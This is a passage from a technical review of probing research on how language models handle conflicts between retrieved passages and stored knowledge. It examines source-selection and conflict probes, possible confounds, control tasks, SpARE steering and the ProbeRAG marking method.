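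The 80.65% score is the best of 76 results, one for each layer of the three models, and picking the best after seeing them all inflates it. If no layer transferred at all and the scores scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 32 layers would still average about 60%. The small spread between training runs, 0.04 points at layer 20, doesn't remove this problem, because it reflects only how much the result changes when the researchers repeat the training. The same lucky match between questions and code could recur in every run.

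In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe at layer 23 was only 28.4% accurate on code, so reversing every prediction would have given 71.6%. The probe separated the two kinds of code prompt fairly well but had the labels the wrong way round, much as one of Yen's probes did on biographies. The peak in the larger model might be a similar accident in which the labels happened to be the right way round. The rise and fall across four neighbouring layers makes a pure fluke less likely, though neighbouring layers share most of their contents. A nonlinear probe did not reproduce the peak. It scored 50.04% at layer 20 of the largest model, and its best result, 74.2%, came from the smallest.

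Even if the peak in transfer accuracy is real, a developer with only question data could not have found it, because accuracy on questions was highest at the last layer, where transfer to code was 50%. A fair estimate would require choosing the layer with one set of code prompts and measuring accuracy on another. The low accuracy scores may also be misleading, since a probe that puts every prompt in the same class can still have a high AUROC.

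### Learning the source without a conflict

Zhao et al. and Tighidet et al. trained their source-selection probes on prompts in which two sources compete, but Brink et al. used prompts with only one source. They took names from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and tested in three ways whether the model knew each one: with a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, with a direct question, and with the original text cut off just before the name. If any test produced the name, they deleted it from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left it in so that the model had to get it from the passage, and deleted a different name to keep the passages similar. A short cue at the end prompted the model to supply the name. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models.

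The main probe is linear and takes as input an average of all layers, weighted by values learned in training. It did better at the last token of the name, with a macro-F1 of 0.935 to 0.958, than at the first token of the answer. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain part of the result but not most of it. At the first token of the answer, the learned weights peak at layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 in Mistral-7B and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

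The Llama figure is close to the layers where Zhao and colleagues' source-selection probes peak, although these prompts contain no conflict. This weakens the argument that the source signal peaks late because the model must first detect a conflict. The comparison is imperfect because Brink and colleagues read the activations after the model has picked the first token of its answer. Their probe therefore identifies the source of an answer that has already begun and doesn't strictly predict it.

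Without retraining, the probe was 92% to 99.6% accurate on questions from SQuAD and 95.5% to 99.6% on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. These figures are less impressive than they seem because the SQuAD questions came with a passage and the WebQuestions ones did not, so a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would have been right every time. Brink and colleagues checked this by adding irrelevant passages to questions that the model could answer from memory, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the irrelevant text contained the words of the answer, accuracy fell to 72%. The accuracy of a nonlinear version fell to 54%, which suggests that this version relied heavily on repeated words.

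The probe also worked on conflicts, which it had never seen in training. On prompts like those Tighidet and colleagues designed, it had a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for their probes at the best layer. It reads activations at a later position, which may account for some of the gain. It did badly on facts about companies and products, which were almost absent from its training data. It scored 0.37 on them in Mistral-7B and 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B, where Tighidet and colleagues' probe scored 0.76.

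In ordinary retrieval, most passages agree with what the model has stored, so either source would usually give the same answer. Abbas and colleagues studied this case by editing the passages after the model had answered and checking which answers changed. In five of the six models they tested, the probability the model gave its answer with the original passage present predicted the source no better than chance. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79, but this mostly measured whether the model knew the fact. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of its answers without any passage, yet 191 of these changed when the passage was edited. The comparison's AUROC on these 220 answers was only 0.65.

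Abbas and colleagues conclude that a detector that reads the model's state while it answers measures the wrong quantity. But they tested only output probabilities, and hidden states may contain more information. When both sources contained the answer, Brink and colleagues' probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage, the same share as 191 out of 220. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and questions were different. Editing the passages in Brink and colleagues' examples would show whether their probe is right about individual answers.

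### What makes a model follow one source

A source-selection probe trained under one set of conditions may do badly under another, because small changes to a prompt can reverse the model's choice. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, the instruction had the largest effect, but how well known the fact was also mattered. After stating its own answer in an earlier turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a contradicting sentence in 95% of cases about the most obscure subjects and 72% of cases about the best known. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the wording of the question alone could change the rate of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points, and that a coherent passage favoured the false answer more than a single sentence did in all 31 models they tested. When Lou and colleagues increased the number of supporting passages from one to eight, the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed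 them rose from 49% to 74%. Larger models tend to rely more on memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, Abbas and colleagues attributed 1.2% of answers to memory at 0.5 billion parameters and 13.3% at 14 billion, although the figure for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was 15.7%. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, post-training raised the rate of stored answers by 21 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.

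## Whether the probe reads conflict or something that accompanies it

A probe that separates two groups of prompts has detected some difference between them, but not necessarily the one the labels describe. Zhao and colleagues label each prompt by whether its passage agrees or conflicts with the model's stored answer. Any other difference between the two kinds of passage could produce the same 90% accuracy, and the passages in the MASH example differ in at least four other ways.

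A program edited the Stevenson passage and may have left in a date or a relative's name that fits only Morgan. The claim is false, and the text is improbable because a model trained on text about the series will give "Stevenson" a low probability after "Colonel Potter was played by". If the model follows the passage, it is about to give an answer it would not have given by itself, whereas after the Morgan passage it gives its usual one. A probe that detected any one of these differences would classify both prompts correctly. Nearly every conflicting NQSwap passage is likewise edited, improbable and false, and whenever the model follows such a passage, it gives an answer it would not have given by itself.

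These explanations make different predictions about other prompts. The table shows which of two prompts should get the higher score under each explanation.

| Prompts compared | Conflict | Edited text | Improbable text | False claim | Unfamiliar answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson passage or Morgan passage | Stevenson | Stevenson | Stevenson | Stevenson | Stevenson |
| Swapped or original passage, fact unknown to the model | equal | swapped | about equal | equal | equal |
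| True passage against a false stored belief, or false passage that agrees with it | true | equal | true | false | true |
| Conflicting passage that the model follows or ignores | equal | equal | equal | equal | followed |
| Oddly worded or ordinary passage, both agreeing | equal | odd | odd | equal | equal |

The "false claim" column is based on the assumption that a model can recognise a falsehood only if it has some information about the subject. Improbable text is the hardest explanation to rule out, because its column differs from the conflict column only in the last row.

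### Swapped passages about unknown facts

Suppose a passage names the actor who played a minor character in an obscure series, and the model has no stored knowledge of who played the part. Replacing the name with another actor's changes the text without creating a conflict. A probe that detects conflict should give both versions the same low score, but one that detects edits should still flag the altered version.

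None of the conflict-probe studies described above reports this test. Yen came closest by applying the NQSwap probe to claims that were faithful to their source biographies. At the last layer, the probe tended to score these claims higher when the biography contained an altered year (AUROC 0.76), as an edit detector would. But the biographies with and without an altered year also came with different instructions, and random weights often separated the two groups as well as the probe did.

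Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide material for a proper test in *DYNAMICQA*, a collection of about 5,000 questions that each have an original Wikipedia passage and a copy with the answer swapped. Without a passage, the three 7-billion-parameter models they tested answered only 7% to 13% of these questions correctly. Researchers would still have to remove the questions for which a model has stored a wrong answer, perhaps by sampling several answers to each question and keeping only the questions where the answers vary.

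### True passages and false beliefs

Experiments with NQSwap and Macnoise can use only questions that the model answers correctly, so every conflicting passage is also false. Most of the altered facts that *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses to train ProbeRAG's detectors are false too. A probe trained on such data could realistically be detecting falsehood rather than conflict, because earlier work cited by Lou and colleagues found directions for truthfulness in activations and showed that they carry over between datasets.

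ConflictQA separates falsehood from conflict because the passage that conflicts with the model's answer is often true. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the true passage about Otto Preminger conflicts with that answer. A probe that detected only falsehood should therefore do badly on ConflictQA, but Zhao and colleagues found the same trend there as on the other two datasets. This is good evidence that falsehood alone doesn't explain the signal.

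This evidence has two gaps. First, Zhao and colleagues trained a new probe for ConflictQA, so the result doesn't show what the NQSwap probe had learned. A direct test would apply the NQSwap probe, without retraining, to passages like the one about Preminger, but none of the studies reports such a test. Second, ConflictQA introduces authorship as a new cue. The tested model wrote the agreeing passages and ChatGPT wrote the conflicting ones, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the two models' writing.

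Testing the probe on facts that have changed since the model's training would avoid both this cue and the editing cue. For example, a recent document that names a new office-holder is true and unedited, but it contradicts the model's outdated stored answer.

### Conflicts that the model answers from memory

If the probe detects conflict, it should flag the Stevenson passage even when the model answers "Morgan". It should miss these cases if it only detects that the model is about to give an unfamiliar answer.

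The conflict probe's 90% accuracy on NQSwap doesn't establish that it reads conflict. By a rough calculation, a detector that responds only to unfamiliar answers, and never flags an agreeing prompt, could come within a few points of that figure. In their follow-up study, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama3-8B gave its stored answer to 26.6% of conflicting NQSwap prompts and the passage's answer to 42.7%, with the rest matching neither exactly. If the detector flagged both the passage's answers and those matching neither source, it would catch 73.4% of the conflicts and be 87% accurate overall. If it flagged only the passage's answers, it would be 71% accurate. On Macnoise, the same calculation gives 85% to 91%.

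Source selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the conflict probe peaks at an earlier layer than the source-selection probes. If it relied only on source selection, it would have to predict the model's answer almost perfectly at that layer to reach even 87% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues could check this with data they already have by reporting the conflict probe's accuracy separately for prompts answered from the passage and from memory.

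Tang and colleagues distinguish an "objective conflict", which exists between the input and the model's stored knowledge whatever the model does with it, from an "effective conflict", which becomes active while the model reasons. When they gave their three models false text, 11% to 14% of the responses contained no effective conflict. Those responses are the cases needed for this test, but they trained their probe on effective conflicts, so it learned to classify such responses as free of conflict.

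In Yen's comparison of restored and copied years, the NQSwap probe scored the restored years higher at the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that detected only the conflict in the source text would have scored both groups alike, and one that detected unfamiliar answers would have scored the copied years higher. The NQSwap probe may have been responding to the contradiction between the biography and the claim the model had just written.

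The probe might instead distinguish recalling from copying. Yen tested this with biographies that contained no altered facts, comparing 308 claims that restated the text with 157 that added remembered details. The AUROC was 0.67 at the last layer and no higher than 0.70 at any layer. The difference between recalling and copying therefore explains at most part of the 0.98, although the two sets of claims also differed in content.

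### A classifier that sees only the text

A classifier given only the passages, without the model's activations, would show how much of the 90% comes from clumsy editing. It should have little factual knowledge, because a large language model could use what it has learned to identify as false the claim that Stevenson played Potter. If this classifier came close to 90%, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that it detects conflict.

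Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison. Hong and colleagues found mismatches in 27.5% of swapped passages. A classifier that detected only these mismatches, catching all of them with no false alarms, would be 64% accurate on balanced data, far below the probe. Other traces of editing, such as a name that is rare in texts on that subject, could raise its accuracy. For source selection, Brink and colleagues did run text-only classifiers, which scored well above chance but far below the probe.

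On the biographies, Yen found that comparing texts worked better than reading activations. A model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another separated restored from copied years with an AUROC of 0.998. Yen points out that this mainly shows that the task was easy, because a restored year differs visibly from the year in the source. Probes trained directly on the claims also reached 0.96 or more at every layer, even when the claims differed only in which version of the biography they came from.

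A knowledge conflict can itself raise perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a given model. If the model has stored Morgan, the name Stevenson will raise the perplexity of the passage. A perplexity score that matched the probe would therefore not prove that the probe had missed the conflict, because both might be measuring it.

Researchers could instead vary improbability while keeping the conflict fixed. *Task Matters* provides suitable passages. It used a language model to make contradicting passages less plausible while keeping the contradiction, then used two other models to check the results. If the probe detects conflict, the plausible and implausible versions should get similar scores. An equally important test would use strangely worded passages that agree with the stored answer, but the dataset doesn't include any. If the probe flagged those, it would be detecting improbable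 text.

### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights might succeed by memorising its training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by remembering individual words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

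| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally good at the real task, but the nonlinear one was much better at memorising. This favours the linear probes used on NQSwap and is a reason to be more cautious about ProbeRAG's three-layer detector. Layers can also compare differently on selectivity than on accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points.

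Belinkov's review of probing treats control tasks as one of the main safeguards, but the standard version would reveal little about conflict probes. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for items seen in training. Zhao and colleagues test on new questions, so a control that gave each question a random label would score 50% by design. The selectivity of 40 points would only rule out memorised questions, which the split already does. Assigning random labels to names would be more useful, since NQSwap takes its replacements from the answers to other questions and some names probably appear in both the training and test data.

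*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unnaturally simple. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed network had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property being probed. That goes too far for conflict, because activations can also encode that a passage is false or badly edited, and the probe may be reading that instead.

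A control built around the suspected shortcut would be more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but destroyed any other information in the labels. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

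The same idea would work for conflict. Researchers could group prompts by how improbable their passages are and shuffle the "conflict" labels within each group. A probe that detected only improbability would do about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones.

None of the studies reports a control of this kind for a conflict probe. Yen came closest by training 30 probes on NQSwap with shuffled labels and applying them to the biography claims. In the comparison of restored and copied years, the real probe scored above the range of the shuffled probes at only 4 of 21 layers, well short of the half that Yen had set in advance as the standard. But this tests whether the probe transfers to biographies. On NQSwap itself, probes trained on shuffled labels would presumably score about 50%. ProbeRAG's "random probe", which scored 49.6%, is an untrained classifier, so its score is only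 a baseline for guessing.

### How the probe responds to steering

The tests so far compare different prompts, but another approach is to change the activations and observe how the probe responds. In their follow-up study, Zhao and colleagues edited Llama3-8B's hidden states at layer 15 while it processed conflicting prompts, steering the model towards its stored answer or the passage, and then applied the conflict probes. After steering towards the stored answer, the probes' performance fell immediately, and the hidden states became more like those from agreeing prompts. After steering towards the passage, the probes' performance rose.

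The conflict signal may be part of how the model chooses its answer. Both might depend on how much information from the passage reaches the final position, so that the model would show the conflict signal and answer Stevenson when a lot of the Stevenson passage gets there, and do neither when little does. The opposite effects of the two edits support such a link, because an edit that merely damaged the hidden state should have lowered performance in both directions. But Zhao and colleagues edited features related to source selection and then measured the conflict signal, which doesn't show that changing the signal would change the answer.

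The other reading is that the probe partly detects source selection. Suppose the probe's weights w stay fixed and the edit adds a vector d to the hidden state h. The probe's weighted sum then changes from w · h to

w · (h + d) = w · h + w · d

At the edited layer, this change is arithmetic and involves no further processing by the model, so a fall in the score there means only that w and d overlap. Zhao and colleagues chose the features to edit by comparing conflicting prompts that the model answered from the passage with those it answered from memory. Both groups contain a conflict, so the edit should barely affect the score of a probe that detects only conflict.

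Steering towards the stored answer lowered the conflict signal, which is evidence against explaining the overlap by differences in the strength of conflicts. On that explanation, the probe could still be reading conflict, because a firmly stored fact could both produce a stronger conflict and be more likely to determine the model's answer. But steering towards the stored answer should then have raised the signal.

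Lou and colleagues found a similar mixture in their steering direction. They kept only the conflicting prompts that the model answered from the passage, so every example of conflict in their data was also an example of following the passage. The direction also improved the use of retrieved documents, chat histories and written rules. They conclude that it represents a general preference for external information, not something specific to factual conflicts.

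The second reading fits the steering results better because it follows from how Zhao and colleagues made the edits. It implies that source selection accounts for at least part of the probe's score. Applying the same edits to agreeing prompts would help measure that contribution. The Morgan passage, for example, creates no conflict whichever source the model uses. If steering towards the passage made the probe classify the prompt as conflicting, the probe would be responding to source selection. The follow-up study describes the probe's response only for conflicting prompts.

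### Facts without a single stored answer

All these tests assume that the model has stored one answer for the passage to contradict, but for some facts it may have stored several. For example, training texts from different years name different coaches for the same football club, and a closed-book test with greedy decoding returns only the most probable name. If the passage names another coach that the model has stored, the example is still labeled "conflict", although the passage agrees with part of what the model has learned.

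To study such facts, Marjanović and colleagues sorted questions by whether they concerned static, changing or disputed facts. Static facts had no recorded edits in the database Wikidata, changing facts had more than one, and disputed facts came from controversial Wikipedia pages where one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back. They then counted how often a passage changed a model's answer to the one stated in the passage.

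| Type of fact | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Changing | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Disputed | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

In all three models, passages changed answers about static facts most often. Augenstein (2025) calls this result counterintuitive in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture that summarises this work. The result is also inconvenient, because facts that change over time are a main reason to supply documents. However, the models rarely gave the right answer without a passage, so few of the changed answers replaced a correct stored fact.

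Marjanović and colleagues' explanation is that several stored answers compete, which makes it harder for the passage to change the model's answer. Their evidence for this competition is mixed. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more in meaning. For Llama-2 without a passage, the average was 17.7 for static facts, 17.4 for changing facts and 19.0 for disputed ones. If changing facts had more competing answers than static facts, their average should have been clearly higher. Among the changing facts, semantic entropy was almost uncorrelated with how far the passage shifted the model's answers (0.003). The number of Wikidata edits was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27.

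None of this work probed activations, and none of the conflict-probe studies reports separate results for changing or disputed facts. If a probe measures how strongly the passage contradicts what the model expects, its score should be lower when the passage names one of several stored answers than when it names an answer the model has not stored. An edit detector would score both cases the same. Competition between stored answers may also appear at a different depth in the network. Pham and colleagues found such conflicts in the last few layers of their small models, well past the depth where the Llama probes peak, though they note that very few studies have examined conflicts within the weights.

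Natural examples for these tests may be hard to collect. Augenstein reports that conflicts were rare in a dataset of real web documents retrieved to check claims, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their influence.

### The case for the probe

Zhao and colleagues split their data by question, but this does not guard against cues that occur across the whole dataset, such as signs of editing, because these help the probe just as much on new questions.

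Zhao and colleagues' results on three datasets are a better defence, because one kind of editing mark is unlikely to explain the probes' success on passages with three different origins. But each dataset had its own probe, which could have learned a cue specific to that dataset. They reply, in effect, that Llama2-7B's probes perform best at the same depth on every dataset, which would be a coincidence if the probes relied on unrelated cues.

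Transfer to new benchmarks addresses the objection about editing more directly, because a detector that relies on the marks of one dataset should fail on others. ProbeRAG's detectors stayed at 80% to 89% accuracy on three datasets they had not seen. But in Bae and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on questions performed close to chance on code at most layers, so whatever the probes detect may not extend far beyond factual statements. Because the conflicting statements in ProbeRAG's new datasets are also mostly false, transfer to them does little to test the falsehood explanation, for which ConflictQA remains the best evidence.

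The only alternative explanation that fits all these results is that the probe detects improbable text. Altered facts are improbable to a model that has stored the originals. In ConflictQA, the model wrote the agreeing passage and ChatGPT wrote the conflicting one, and a model generally assigns higher probability to its own writing. This explanation is also the one most closely tied to conflict, because storing a fact makes text that contradicts it improbable. If it is correct, a developer would see false alarms on documents that agree with the model but are unusually written or cover an unfamiliar subject.

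## Acting on the signal before the model answers

A conflict probe has no effect until a developer connects it to a program that controls what happens next. That program can act before the model generates any text.

The search component fetches a document and the model processes the prompt as usual. When the computation at the final position reaches the chosen layer, say layer 14 of Llama3-8B, the program copies the hidden state and calculates the probe's score. If the score is below a threshold, the model answers normally. If it is above, the program can warn the user that the document may contradict the model's stored knowledge, fetch more documents, withhold the answer, or steer the model towards either the document or its stored knowledge.

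A false alarm does more harm under some of these responses than others. A needless warning takes a moment to read, a needless abstention leaves the user without an answer, and steering could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Steering also requires deciding which source to trust, and the probe's score doesn't indicate which one is right. The probe should raise the same alarm for the false passage about McLean Stevenson as for a true document that names a new office-holder.

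Fetching more documents postpones that decision, but the new documents may be no better. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, found that their search component returned low-quality documents 12 times as often as high-quality ones. They think this is because simple, confident text resembles users' questions more closely. A second search could therefore return more copies of the same error, and models follow a false answer more often when several passages support it.

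### Choosing a threshold

Suppose again that a probe catches 90% of conflicts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of other prompts (its specificity), and that one prompt in twenty contains a conflict. Out of 1,000 prompts, the probe catches 45 of the 50 conflicts but also raises 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its 140 alarms are correct. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 prompts that pass contain a conflict.

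The table shows how the threshold changes these numbers if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Conflicts caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 49 | 290 | 14% |
| As above | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Higher | 41 | 47 | 47% |
| High | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Very high | 15 | 1 | 94% |

The first row might suit a response that takes little compute, such as a second search, and the last two rows suit abstention or steering. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, so a developer would have to measure these numbers on real documents.

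The probe's probabilities also need correcting, because half of its training prompts contained a conflict. In the worked example with four coordinates, the Stevenson prompt received a probability of 0.89, or odds of about 8 to 1. If only one prompt in twenty contains a conflict, the odds before the probe's reading are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are therefore about 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. If missing a conflict is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the program should raise an alarm whenever the corrected probability exceeds 10%, which corresponds to a probe output of 0.68. This calculation works only if the probe's original probabilities are accurate.

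Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, give a real example of how much rarity matters. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct look for medical hazards in 200 doctor-written cases and 200 real patient messages. Two thirds of the written cases contained a hazard, but only 6% of the real messages did. The model was right in 62 of its 84 alarms on the written cases and 3 of its 21 alarms on the real messages. It also caught a smaller share of the hazards in the real messages, but even if it had caught the same share as in the written cases, only about a quarter of its alarms would have been right.

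### Steering with SpARE

Zhao and colleagues introduced a steering method called SpARE in their follow-up study, released in 2024 and published in 2025. SpARE edits the hidden state at the final position while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

Each number in a hidden state contributes to many unrelated features, so a direct edit can have side effects. SpARE therefore first breaks the hidden state down with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites it as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at once:

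h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + b

Each f is the direction of one feature, z is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. The autoencoder for Llama3-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 nonnegative feature values.

The next step is to find the features that go with each source. As for their source-selection probes, Zhao and colleagues sort the hidden states from conflicting prompts by the source of the answer. For each feature Z, they calculate its mutual information with the source Y:

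I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

Mutual information measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. It is zero if the value has the same distribution in both cases. In each layer of Llama3-8B, the method keeps the top-ranked features that together account for 7% of the total mutual information. Features whose average value is higher when the model follows the passage go into the passage set, and the rest go into the memory set.

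To steer towards memory, SpARE removes passage features and adds memory features. If z is a feature's present value and z_C and z_M are the averages for the passage and memory sets, the amounts are

remove: min(z, z_C)

add: max(z_M − z, 0)

To steer towards memory, SpARE reduces passage features and increases memory features. If a passage feature has the value 2 and its average is 3, SpARE removes only 2, its full value. If a memory feature has the value 1 and its average is 4, SpARE adds 3. It then converts these amounts back into directions, multiplies the total change by a strength α, which is 2 for Llama3-8B, and adds the result to the hidden state. To steer towards the passage, it reduces memory features and increases passage features instead. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden state with one rebuilt from the edited features, but the autoencoder lost so much information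 that accuracy fell almost to zero.

The method was tested on prompts with conflicting passages, with edits to layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the intended source. For comparison, it also includes results for prompts with three demonstrations, each with a passage that conflicts with the stored answer and a reply that follows the intended source.

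| Dataset and intended source | No steering | Demonstrations | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQSwap, memory | 26.6 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| NQSwap, passage | 42.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Macnoise, memory | 19.0 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| Macnoise, passage | 69.4 | 51.8 | 92.2 |

SpARE clearly changes which source the model follows, but on NQSwap the demonstrations work nearly as well and don't require access to activations. Steering towards memory is also harder, since more than half of the answers still don't match the stored one. Tang and colleagues similarly found that it was much easier to reinforce the source their multimodal models already preferred than to make them follow the other.

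The edit must both remove and add features. When Zhao and colleagues only removed features, the model gave neither answer, and when they only added features, it did worse than without steering. Adding and removing fixed amounts, regardless of the features' current values, had almost no effect.

The gains also depend on the model. When Lou and colleagues applied SpARE to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NQSwap, answers from memory rose from 33.7% to 58.7%, but answers from the passage rose only from 49.4% to 52.7%. In Qwen3-8B, answers from memory rose by only 2.7 points and answers from the passage by 17.7. Their own single-direction method, which needs no autoencoder, did about as well as SpARE on average. They counted an answer if it appeared anywhere in the first 256 tokens, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues.

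None of these experiments tests the monitor described above. Every SpARE test prompt contains a conflict, and the researchers choose the intended source in advance. In the example with 1,000 prompts, 95 of the 140 edits would be to prompts without a conflict, where SpARE's effect is unknown. Connecting SpARE to the monitor would take little extra computation, though. SpARE changes only the final position, so after an alarm the program could recompute that one token and reuse the results for earlier tokens.

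Choosing which source to favour is the harder problem. The NQSwap results show roughly when each choice helps, if the model responds to true conflicting passages as it does to false ones. Steering every conflict towards the passage produces more correct answers than not steering if the passage is right in more than about 43% of conflicts. Steering towards memory helps if the passage is right in fewer than about 33%. Both estimates count an answer as wrong if it still comes from the other source after steering. A developer whose documents are mostly newer than the model would therefore favour the passage, and one who expects planted text might favour memory. A program that has to decide case by case needs other evidence, such as the document's date or publisher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate model could act as a critic.

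### Marking the conflicting sentences

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes ProbeRAG, which places special markers around every retrieved statement that its probe scores above 0.5. The model then answers from the marked text.

The researchers first fine-tune the model to respond to the markers, using 13,500 questions from ConFiQA. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The training loss is

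loss = (1 − λ) × answer loss + λ × attention loss

The answer loss is the usual next-token prediction loss. The attention loss is the average of 1 minus the attention from later tokens to the marked ones, so it falls as attention to the conflicting statements rises. The researchers set λ to 0.1. Performance was best between 0.1 and 0.3. Above that range, attention to the marked statements kept rising but performance declined, presumably because the model attended too little to the question and the rest of the text.

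One experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied the detector's quality to measure how much the detector contributes. F1 here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one.

| Detector | Detection accuracy | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 |
| Random | 49.6% | 60.3 |
| Two layers, 200 training examples | 56.4% | 65.7 |
| Three layers, 1,000 examples (standard) | 86.7% | 74.4 |
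| Five layers, 5,000 examples | 87.4% | 76.3 |

Randomly placed markers don't help, so the markers' positions matter. The standard detector adds 12.7 points over a fine-tuned version without a detector, but a developer starting with an ordinary model would gain less. On what appears to be the same benchmark, FaithEval, the original model scores 66.9 with the full passage, which is higher than the fine-tuned version without a detector, so the whole system improves on the original model by 7.5 points.

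This approach assumes that the passage is right, since ConFiQA counts the altered facts in its passages as the correct answers. After such training, a model given the Stevenson passage should attend more to the false sentence because that sentence contradicts the stored fact. A developer would want this if the stored fact were outdated, but would want the model to discount the sentence if someone had planted it. The detector flags the conflict without determining which side is right, so the same markers could be used to train a model to distrust the flagged statements, although the researchers didn't test this.

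### Detection without a better answer

The ProbeRAG researchers also trained the model with the markers but without the attention loss. Its F1 on FaithEval was 61.5, almost the same as with no detector. On this benchmark, marking the conflict made little difference unless training also changed how the model attended to it.

Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in longer conversations. They wrote six four-turn scenarios about health, finance, technical safety and the environment. At every turn, a search component added five documents to the prompt, and earlier documents stayed there. Some documents contained misleading claims. The model had to reconcile the evidence in the third turn and make a recommendation in the fourth.

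Models that more often acknowledged contradictions did not give safer advice. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged a contradiction in 51% of its third-turn responses, and an automated judge rated 67% of its recommendations as dangerous. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 12% and 18%. Within each of the four main models, the rate of dangerous advice differed by less than 10 percentage points between conversations with and without an acknowledgement.

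The measurements behind this result are weak. The main judge, a model with 3 billion parameters, agreed with human annotators only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.12). It rated 41% of a sample as dangerous, compared with 15% for the annotators. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches. Errors like these can hide a real relationship. But when people labelled both the acknowledgements and the danger, the difference was still only −2.2 to +1.3 percentage points, which is better evidence that the two are unrelated.

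The researchers also tried to increase acknowledgement by telling the models they could express uncertainty. In Qwen2.5-7B, acknowledgement rose to 87% and the rate of dangerous advice fell from 67% to 35%. In Llama-3-8B, acknowledgement rose from 24% to 92%, but dangerous advice also rose, from 39% to 47%. Passing a probe's alarm to the model as a note in the prompt could have equally unpredictable effects.

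Yu and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, but to predict dangerous advice rather than conflict. Using the hidden states from the third turn, the probe predicted whether the fourth would contain dangerous advice with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the model represents the danger but doesn't use that information. However, the probe was most accurate at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing, so the probe may have picked up a surface feature of the prompt. Its labels also came from the unreliable judge, which would limit any probe's accuracy.

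The gap between what a probe detects and what the model does is clearer when the task is to abstain. SelfAware is a collection of 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 have no knowable answer. A linear probe at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separates the two kinds with 97.4% balanced accuracy. Yet the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and on 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions seem to have little to do with whether a question has an answer. A 3-billion-parameter judge model classified the responses, and only 15 were checked by hand. The probe's task may also have been easy, because the answerable questions came from existing datasets and could differ in style from the unanswerable ones.

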